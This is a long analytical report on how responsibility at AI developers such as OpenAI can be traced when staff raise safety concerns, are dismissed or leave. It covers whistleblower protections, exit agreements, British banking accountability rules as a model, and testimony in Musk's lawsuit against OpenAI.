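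OpenAI has disciplined people over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The dismissals could reflect consistent enforcement. They could also suggest that OpenAI dismisses safety staff in particular, since both men had worked on its superalignment team. But even a fair rule on outside contact would catch many critics, because safety researchers are more likely than most staff both to raise concerns and to talk to outside evaluators.

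OpenAI's general explanation has stayed the same since 1 October, when a spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Its explanation for dismissing Wang is harder to follow. An early statement cited policies on "accessing and handling" information, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, but the spokeswoman later said that Wang's access was not the problem. OpenAI may have meant that Wang was entitled to the access but misused it, though it has not explained how.

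Even if the warnings led to the dismissals, the dismissals might not legally count as retaliation. American whistleblower statutes do not normally protect reports to an outside evaluator, so if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for how he spoke to METR, a court might find that no protected report was involved. His internal complaints and Balesni's discussions with a board member and an executive are more likely to qualify, provided they described the kind of danger or violation that the law covers.

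The public evidence makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI has more to explain because of the missing rule and the confusion over Wang's email, but it may have evidence that would resolve both points.

### What happened next

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

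Their letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If those two complained only internally and kept their jobs, that would support OpenAI's claim that it punishes staff for mishandling information, not for criticism.

None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by late November. California sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Announcing the lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety and accountability (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His allegation concerns the company as a whole, and the state can win without showing why OpenAI dismissed anyone.

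The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, METR was one of the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR's review would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Why developers guard model designs

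A model's architecture, or internal design, may be a developer's most valuable secret. A competitor who learned that a new design worked could avoid months of failed experiments. Anthropic also keeps its architectures from METR because it considers the risk of a leak too high. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about spying that autumn. The Free Press Journal reports that a man accused of bugging the company's sensitive meetings had been arrested only a few weeks earlier.

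Secrecy can also serve safety. After the Astra story, Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a design makes models more capable but harder to read, publishing it could spread the danger that Korbak and Balesni were trying to prevent.

A developer has good reason to investigate leaks, restrict unapproved apps and dismiss someone who knowingly discloses a design. It may also reasonably dismiss an employee who conceals evidence during an inquiry, even if it never proves that anyone leaked a secret. But these reasons cannot justify punishing a critic for conduct that the company tolerates in others.

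Searches of personal phones need tighter limits because they may also reveal that an employee has contacted a regulator or a lawyer. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally prohibits employers from demanding access to personal messages. Employers may still request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, but they may use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding. An outside lawyer could search for the suspected leak and show the company only the relevant messages.

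### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed adult mode. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

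The timing hints at retaliation, because OpenAI was still preparing adult mode and told its well-being council that same month that it would go ahead. Senior colleagues would also have found it hard to miss a vice president's opposition. But an employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously whoever is accused, so there is much less doubt that a rule existed here than in the case of the three researchers.

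The dispute is instead about whether she did what the colleague alleged. It would help most to know when he complained, whether he had a stake in adult mode, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar complaints, but none of this is public. OpenAI shelved adult mode in March, which may suggest that her objections had merit, but that does not show why she lost her job.

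Even if she was dismissed for opposing the plan, she might also have had little protection under California law, because the plan may not have broken any law and harm from erotic chats would not ordinarily count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

### Why outsiders can rarely settle these cases

Companies keep personnel files private, often for good reason. Beiermeister's file may name a colleague who complained in confidence, and the researchers' files may describe the designs that OpenAI was trying to protect. But privacy also lets a company refer to a serious breach without saying what it was, and a former employee can't rebut an accusation if nobody has told her the details.

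She can get part of the file herself. Section 1198.5 of California's Labor Code gives former employees a right to inspect and copy personnel records about their performance or any grievance, normally within 30 days of a written request. The company may argue that records of a leak inquiry fall outside this right or that legal privilege covers its lawyers' notes. She might then have to sue to see the evidence against her.

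Many lawsuits never reach a public judgment. An employment contract may require private arbitration, and a company may offer a settlement in return for silence. California restricts secrecy in settlements of harassment and discrimination claims, but those rules generally do not cover claims of retaliation for a safety report. A settlement also does not show who was right, since a company may pay to avoid revealing its model designs and an employee may accept because she needs the money.

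### Records that would let a tribunal decide

A tribunal can order both sides to produce documents. The best ones date from before either side expected a dispute.

| Question | Records to ask for | In the case of the three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| When did the company first consider dismissal? | The order that opened the inquiry and early messages about its likely outcome | Whether anyone proposed dismissal before the Astra story |
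| What did the decision-maker know? | The signed decision, and the employee's dated warnings with their recipients | Balesni's August proposal and Korbak's complaints about METR's access |
| What was the rule? | The policy in force on each date and proof that staff received it | The rules on Signal and on contact with METR |
| Did the employee have permission? | Job descriptions, approvals and IT requests | Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt, and Wang's requests to remove her email access |
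| How did the company treat others? | A log of similar violations and penalties, without names | Other staff who messaged evaluators on Signal |
| Did the explanation change? | Notes from the exit meetings and the first written reasons | What OpenAI told each researcher on the day |

Wang's claim may be the easiest to test. IT systems usually record the date of a request, so a 2025 ticket asking to remove her access would support an important part of her account. Finding no ticket would weaken it, unless she asked another way.

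A developer could avoid much of the dispute over whether a dismissal was retaliation by giving each dismissed employee written reasons that cite the rule and the conduct that violated it. When the employee has recently raised a safety concern, a board committee could check the file before the decision takes effect. This would take a few days, during which the company could suspend the employee's access to protect its secrets.

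### Whether colleagues are afraid to speak

The three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and no current employee has publicly confirmed it under their own name. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against the claim, because frightened employees would be unlikely to come forward.

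Employees' fear also depends on what they believe about a dismissal, and they may not know the true reason for it. Even a justified dismissal could silence employees who cannot tell which conversations were forbidden. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help whichever side is right about his own case.

The closest thing to such a rule is in OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research. If Apollo's evaluators are approached by employees whom OpenAI has not cleared in advance, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to text quoted by Mowshowitz.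 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

These terms set out what Apollo should do, but not whether an OpenAI engineer may approach an evaluator. They may also discourage her from doing so, because OpenAI would learn of her approach before she could explain her concern in any detail.

OpenAI could collect better evidence of a chilling effect without identifying anyone. It could compare, before and after October, the number of safety reports, the share made anonymously, and the number of staff who agreed to speak to evaluators. A fall in reports would not prove that the dismissals caused it, since OpenAI also paused much of its riskiest work that autumn and there may have been less to report. An outside body could survey staff anonymously about whether they had kept a concern to themselves, and why.

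## Keeping responsibility traceable when staff leave

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI gave up the right to criticise the company under their exit agreements, so resigning did not free those who had been afraid to speak while they worked there.

When an employee leaves, a contract may stop her from saying what she knows, and the company may have nobody left who must answer for what she approved. Solving one problem does not solve the other. A former executive who is free to speak can still ignore questions about a release she approved, and one who wants to explain it may be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

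### OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company. The release also contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms, which Vox made public in May 2024 in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces. The terms banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

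The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why outsiders took so long to learn of it. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, according to AIWI, and more than 500 people may have signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company when he left in April 2024. He said the equity he risked losing was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put it at $1.7–2 million. He still could not reveal OpenAI's secrets, because he was bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. Most departing staff are similarly bound, even at companies with generous exit terms.

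Within a week of the Vox story, OpenAI confirmed in writing that former employees would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. The company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the employee. Senior staff are more likely both to have negotiated such a clause and to have approved a model's release, so the exception may cover some of the most useful witnesses.

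Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the threat to former employees' equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and signed off on them. A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause, but without the signed documents, outsiders would have had only Altman's recollection.

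Former staff have since criticised the company openly. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old terms, this could have put their equity at risk.

### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, the 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to make four commitments:

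1. Not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by blocking vested equity or other benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
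4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept because it covers information the company has a right to protect. The signatories narrowed it by agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists.

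Six signatories appear on the letter only as "Anonymous". The organisers presumably knew who the six were, so their signatures were probably confidential rather than anonymous. Two of them had already left OpenAI, which suggests that some former staff still feared the company despite its promise not to enforce the old terms, though these two may have been worried about a new employer instead.

OpenAI insiders also complained to the SEC about the contracts. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 that referred to a formal complaint already filed. The insiders alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive rewards for whistleblowing.

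In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, under Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing reports to the commission. The commission knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting. OpenAI's change of policy therefore did not necessarily protect it from a penalty for its earlier terms.

In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for OpenAI's revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations since 2023, and a record of every employee request to give information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. That record would show whether the consent requirement had ever kept information from the government.

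### What exit terms and published policies say in 2026

The public can read more about developers' whistleblowing policies than about their contracts.

| Developer | What it has said about criticism by former staff | Published whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Standard exit papers no longer ban it, but mutual agreements still apply | Full policy, expanded in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Standard severance agreements no longer ban it, but mutual agreements still apply | Partial policy, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
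| Google DeepMind | New contracts do not ban it; existing ones do, but Google says it will not enforce the ban against leavers | No full policy by January 2026 |
| Meta and xAI | No public statement protecting safety reports from such terms by January 2026 | No full policy by January 2026 |

The entries for Meta and xAI are based on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, as summarised by AIWI. The index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports. OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored zero. But Google's contracts contained the lifetime ban on criticism that became public in October. The index scored companies on their public statements, so a good score did not guarantee that an employee could safely ignore her own contract.

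OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first. It gives the example of the California attorney general's hotline, which staff can use to report breaches of SB 53, among other concerns. Staff may also report to the Compliance team or through the anonymous Integrity Line, which that team runs.

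OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns and says the review is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to determine whether "the right decision makers" made the decision with enough information. This test is sensible, but Compliance can apply it to an old release only if the files show who made the decision and what they had read.

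OpenAI's policy offers little to people who have left. It applies to current employees, contractors and others providing services, and mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. A researcher who resigned in San Francisco would have no clear promise that OpenAI would treat her report as it would a current employee's. The policy therefore falls short of the second request in the *Right to Warn* letter. It also falls short of the third, because although it expressly protects reports to authorities, it protects public disclosure only in the European appendix and lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct.

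The policy's examples of misconduct include "using non-approved communication channels", which is relevant to the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. OpenAI therefore had a published rule that could cover Signal, but the policy does not list the approved channels or say when using another one justifies dismissal.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers, though there are few strong policies to compare it with. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public policy, although the company had described its protections in a survey response. Anthropic published part of its rules the next month, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). These rules cover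 suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee worried about something that policy permits could not rely on them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that the company never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity and that anyone who signed one is free to say so. He added that Anthropic would continue to honour its mutual agreements.

Other companies have resisted publishing anything. When AIWI campaigned for developers to release their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

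LawAI points out that the law which let OpenAI write its old exit terms has not changed. An employee should therefore read the actual agreement before she signs it, and ask a lawyer whether it allows her to report to authorities, criticise the company and mention the agreement.

### What a former employee can no longer supply

A former approver may be willing to talk but unable to help much, and some of what she knew was never in the files. Suppose an executive accepted a weak safety filter because an engineer told her a second safeguard would be ready within a week. If nobody wrote that down, the record shows only that she accepted a weak filter. If the second safeguard was then cancelled, her successor would not know that the approval had depended on it.

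Dissent is also easy to lose. The minutes may record a unanimous recommendation even if one adviser argued against the release for an hour before giving in. After she leaves, nobody at the company has much reason to correct that impression.

She also loses access to the files the day she leaves, so she cannot check her memory of a test result against the report. Taking copies is risky because OpenAI's policy lists removing company documents as theft unless the law protects it. Her right to see her own personnel records is unlikely to cover a model's safety tests.

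Finally, she has no authority to correct the record. If the company publishes an account of the decision that she considers wrong, she can ask the company to change it, or she can contradict it publicly. Contradicting it may require revealing details she has promised to keep confidential.

A company could reduce these losses by letting every departing decision-maker read the record of her major approvals and attach a dated correction. It could also add a cooperation clause to her exit agreement, requiring her to answer questions about those approvals for three years, with access to the relevant files and payment for her time. American companies often use such clauses to get help with lawsuits. To keep responsibility traceable, the clause would need to cover questions from the board and regulators, and to state that she must answer them accurately even when the answers reflect badly on the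 company.

### Who inherited the work of OpenAI's disbanded teams

When a company dissolves a team, the commitments it made to that team may lapse too. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would give the team 20% of its computing power over four years. In May 2024 both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had about 25 remaining members, and planned to fold its work into broader research efforts.

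A later article in Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the computing pledge. The original announcement referred to 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", which would be a fixed amount. Some news reports described a share of all its computing power, which would have required far more as the company grew. The four years end in mid-2027, so OpenAI could still say which of the two it meant, how much computing power it has provided and who is now responsible for the rest.

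John Schulman, another co-founder, took over leadership of the alignment work and left for Anthropic three months later. Even naming a successor is of limited use if nobody records which responsibilities he took on and who took them over from him.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and described the handover in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams. Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team led by Joshua Achiam.

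OpenAI later disbanded that team as well. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved elsewhere in the company and that Achiam became "chief futurist". Anyone tracing a project from Brundage's team would therefore have to follow it through two reorganisations, and anyone tracing a commitment from the Preparedness team would have to follow it through the August 2026 reorganisation.

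When a company reorganises a team, outsiders cannot tell whether it has abandoned the team's work or moved the specialists into the groups that build models, where they may have more influence than in a separate unit. Stelling and colleagues describe the same problem with safety frameworks, where a missing change log makes it hard to tell reasonable adaptation from a weakened promise.

When staff leave, a company could help keep responsibility traceable with a short transfer list that gives, for each public commitment, the old owner, the new owner, the deadline and any work the company has decided to stop. OpenAI's list for Superalignment would have had to include the computing pledge, and someone would have had to take responsibility for the pledge or cancel it openly.

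### The Senior Managers Regime in British finance

Britain has tried to solve this problem in banking. After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming that they did not know what was happening or that everyone had made the decision together. Parliament replaced the old rules with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, enforce it.

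**Statements of responsibilities.** Section 60 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires a bank to apply for approval before someone becomes a senior manager, and to file a statement of what that person will be responsible for managing. Section 62A requires a revised statement if those responsibilities change significantly. The regulator can therefore look up who held a responsibility on a particular day.

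An AI developer could write such statements of responsibility without any new law. One would name the person who approves releases, including anyone the chief executive designates. Others would cover internal use, incident reporting and each public commitment. The developer would have to lodge the statements with someone other than management for them to be useful after a dispute. New York's new AI office is one candidate, because it belongs to a department that already supervises banks.

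**Handover notes.** Chapter 25 of the FCA's rules on systems and controls requires a bank to take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information she needs, including details of possible breaches that remain unresolved. In its guidance, the FCA suggests that her predecessor could write a handover document that includes his opinions, but accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

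A handover meeting would often be impractical at an AI developer, where a researcher may lose access the day they resign. The company could instead ask each decision-maker to keep a list of open risks and conditions and update it after every release. Their successor would then have the list even if the two never met.

**Regulatory references.** Chapter 22 of the same rules requires a bank to ask for references from everyone who employed an applicant in the past six years. Those employers must disclose certain breaches and disciplinary findings. If an employer discovers a problem within six years of the person leaving, it must generally update the reference. It may not sign an agreement that limits what it can disclose, so a manager cannot negotiate a clean reference as part of her exit.

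The system works because every bank is subject to the same rules. AI developers would need a statute or an industry agreement to create common rules, and references would pose a greater risk to their staff. OpenAI says it dismissed three researchers over a serious breach of trust, which they dispute. If references were compulsory, every future employer could receive the company's account of the dismissals. The researchers would need the right to see the reference and attach a reply, and the company should have to leave out any allegation it had refused to explain to them.

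Section 66A of the 2000 act allows the FCA to act against anyone who has "at any time" been a senior manager, including those who have since left. If the bank broke a rule in an area while a manager was responsible for it, the FCA must show that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The FCA normally has six years from learning of the misconduct to begin proceedings. The PRA has equivalent powers.

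In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023, after Carlos Abarca had left his job as TSB's chief information officer, the PRA fined him £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank managed its main IT supplier adequately.

The case resembles a contested model release because it involved a technical launch, doubts about whether the system was ready and an executive who had since left. It took five years. California could not bring a similar case under current law, because SB 53's penalties apply to large developers, not their executives. A legislature would have to create the power to penalize executives, and a regulator would need a clear definition of an approver's duties before it could show that she had failed to meet them.

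The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is limited. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had a positive effect, but they were answering their own regulator. The Treasury and both regulators proposed ways to lighten the regime in July 2025, so anyone copying a rule should check the latest text.

### Recovering pay and keeping records

A former executive cannot be dismissed, but she may still hold pay that depended on the decision. The SEC's Rule 10D-1 requires American listed companies that correct materially wrong accounts to recover some incentive pay from current and former executives, even those who were not at fault. The rule would not cover a safety failure at a company whose accounts were accurate. British rules for senior bankers come closer to covering such a failure, because the grounds for reclaiming bonuses include misbehaviour, material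 error and a serious failure of risk management. The PRA requires banks to be able to reclaim these bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, or ten if an investigation is under way.

At an AI developer, most of this money would be equity, and a right to take it back would bring back the threat in OpenAI's old exit agreements. A safe version would list a few specific triggers, such as hiding a test result from the people deciding on a release. An independent committee would apply them, and the contract would state that criticism and protected reports can never be triggers. California prohibits employers from taking back wages already paid, so a company would do better to defer part of an executive's award than to reclaim it later.

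Auditing offers a good model for keeping records. Under the SEC's Rule 2-06, auditors of listed companies must keep the documents behind their conclusions for seven years. They must also keep documents that are inconsistent with the final conclusion, which preserves evidence of disagreement.

A similar rule for AI would cover the test reports, the advice, any dissent and the messages in which people made the decision. The retention period should start when the company withdraws the model, because harm can appear long after release. When a decision-maker leaves, the company would also have to preserve their account before it is deleted on the usual schedule. Disappearing messages on a private app would defeat the rule, so developers have a legitimate reason to require approved channels for release decisions.

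### Scapegoats and deterred recruits

Executives have reason to fear that a named approver will be made a scapegoat. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and the approver may have relied on tests that someone else designed badly. The regulators do not appear to have fined any other TSB executive, although the migration involved much of the bank. A company could also give the title to a head of safety who has no real power to stop a launch.

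The best protection is to place responsibility with whoever has the power. If the chief executive can overrule the head of safety, the chief executive should sign. The British test also helps, because the regulator must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. An approver who asked hard questions and received false answers should pass it.

The other objection to personal liability is that good candidates will refuse the job. They can earn as much in research posts that don't require them to sign anything, and the most careful people may be the first to decline. Developers could offer insurance for legal costs and limit personal liability to dishonest or clearly unreasonable decisions. Some candidates would still be deterred, which would be worth accepting for the few people who approve releases, but not for the dozens who run tests, because their candour matters more than their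 liability.

### An approver who leaves after three months

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on 1 March. Its safety filter stops 96 of 100 test attempts to get help breaking into computer networks. The chief executive has designated a vice president to decide on the release, and she approves it on two conditions. Engineers must start monitoring suspicious accounts by 30 April and repeat the test after any change to the filter. One of the vice president's five advisers objects that four failures in 100 are too many.

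She leaves on 1 June, with the monitoring still unfinished. In August her successor approves a looser filter, because the old one was refusing legitimate questions, and nobody repeats the test. At the start of December, nine months after release, criminals use the model to help shut down a hospital's computers.

| Question | Without the two documents | With a signed decision record and handover note |
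|---|---|---|
| Who approved the release? | "Leadership", unless someone remembers the designation | The vice president, on a known date |
| What did she know? | The test report exists, but nothing shows that she read it | She had read the report and discussed the four failures |
| Why did she accept the risk? | A sentence in the system card calls it acceptable | She relied on the monitoring and on future tests |
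| Did anyone object? | Only if the adviser comes forward | One adviser did, and the record includes her reply |
| Was the monitoring ready when she left? | Engineering logs may show this, if they survive | No, it was a month late |
| Who had to finish it and repeat the test? | Her successor can say that nobody told him | Her successor, who signed for both conditions |

Without the documents, the vice president is the easiest person to blame. She approved the model but has since left, so she cannot open the files to show that she set conditions. Her successor can truthfully say that the model was released before he took the job.

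With them, the two share responsibility. She has to explain why she let her own deadline pass in April and kept the model on sale, while he has to explain why the monitoring was still missing six months after he took over and why he changed the filter without a test. The company may be liable either way. The record may therefore help her more than it hurts her, which partly answers the fear of scapegoating.

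The documents would not show whether the looser filter caused the attack, because the criminals might have been among the four in 100 who got past the original one. Investigators would need the logs of the criminals' conversations with the model and a new test of both filters. They should also compare the decision record with the messages and drafts from the same week, in case she wrote the record to protect herself.

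The vice president should sign before the release, and the successor should sign the handover note when he takes over. The board's safety committee should receive a copy of each document the day it is signed. If the company put either document together in December, it would mainly be evidence of what the company wanted people to believe after the attack.

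## Getting answers under oath

A signed decision record shows what an approver wrote, but somebody may still need to ask what she left out. Once she has left the company, she can ignore a journalist's email or a letter from a member of Congress. Courts, legislatures and regulators have stronger powers, and all three used them on AI developers in 2026.

### Four ways to get an answer

A voluntary appearance is usually the quickest way to get testimony. The witness agrees to come and can decline any question. If she takes an oath, a deliberate lie can be perjury, but the oath does not oblige her to stay.

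A subpoena can legally require someone to testify. In a lawsuit, lawyers for either side can usually issue one, and the judge can punish anyone who disobeys it. A legislature can use subpoenas to investigate matters it could legislate on, and a regulator can use them within its own field. Legislatures and regulators normally have to ask a court to enforce their subpoenas.

In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial while a court reporter records every answer. US federal courts normally limit a deposition to one day of seven hours. Elon Musk gave one in September 2025 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and the transcript became public before the trial, according to The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’*. He admitted that he "was mistaken" about donating $100 million to OpenAI. His amended complaint put the figure at about $44.8 million.

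A document demand requires a person or company to hand over existing emails, reports and messages. In a federal lawsuit, a company that withholds a document as legally privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to challenge the claim.

| Tool | Confidentiality agreement | Legal privilege | Witness who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary appearance | Still binds her, unless whistleblower law protects what she says | She should not reveal the company's legal advice | She can decline |
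| Subpoena to testify | Rarely excuses silence, but a judge may seal the record | She may have to refuse questions about the company's legal advice | It still binds her, within geographical limits |
| Deposition | Rarely excuses silence, but a court order can limit who reads the transcript | The company's lawyer can object, and a judge decides | Lawyers usually have to subpoena her personally |
| Document demand | Rarely excuses refusal, but a court order can limit who reads the files | The company lists what it withholds | The company still has its files, but messages on her own phone may need a separate subpoena |

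A confidentiality agreement is a private contract, so it cannot cancel a court's power to hear evidence. Many agreements require the witness to tell the company when she receives a subpoena, which gives the company time to object. A subpoena can help an insider who wants to talk, because her former employer will find it much harder to sue her over answers the law required.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential conversations between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, is a stronger barrier. The privilege over a company's legal advice belongs to the company, so a former executive cannot waive it. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. An executive who told a lawyer that a safety filter had failed may refuse to repeat the conversation, but she must still say whether the filter failed. Copying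 a lawyer into a routine test report does not make the report privileged. Separately, a witness may refuse to incriminate herself, a right that companies do not have.

A federal court can generally order a person to attend a trial only within 100 miles of where she lives or works, or in some cases within her state. Lawyers can instead record themselves questioning a distant witness near her home and play the recording to the jury.

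### Testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the company's restructuring and award OpenAI's nonprofit arm damages that news outlets put at $130–150 billion.

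The case was therefore about OpenAI's mission and structure. Safety came up because the mission is to benefit humanity, but the jury did not have to decide whether any particular release was safe.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that GPT-4 reached users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the board to review major releases. A June 2024 New York Times report supports her claim. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested the model in India, through its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that the test had used an early version without the board's review.

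To trace responsibility, an investigator would still need to know who at Microsoft started the test and who at OpenAI knew about it. Campbell could help if she saw the messages or attended the meetings. If she only heard about the test from colleagues, they would be better witnesses.

She knew first-hand what happened to her team. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that she saw OpenAI shift its focus from research toward commercial products, and that she left after learning it would dissolve the AGI Readiness team. Her view that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work is an informed opinion.

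When defence lawyers tested her account in cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed the kind of computing power Microsoft supplied, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer only partly supported OpenAI's argument that it had to raise large sums to build safe AI.

In recorded testimony, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She could speak first-hand about what he had told her. Murati now runs her own AI company, which may give her an interest in damaging OpenAI. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, which makes her criticism harder to dismiss as hostility.

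The jury also watched recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. This is good evidence of why the board acted. Her account of a "toxic culture" is weaker evidence because it relied on what other people had told the board.

Helen Toner, another of those directors, had said publicly in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. At the trial, Shivon Zilis, also a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that launch. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs support from someone without those ties, and Toner's earlier statement provides some.

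Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and co-founder Ilya Sutskever to challenge Altman when he took the stand. He replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The lawyers also questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he holds a stake. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had earlier questioned Musk, implying that his safety concerns grew stronger whenever someone else was in control. These exchanges revealed more about the two men's interests than about how anyone approved a release.

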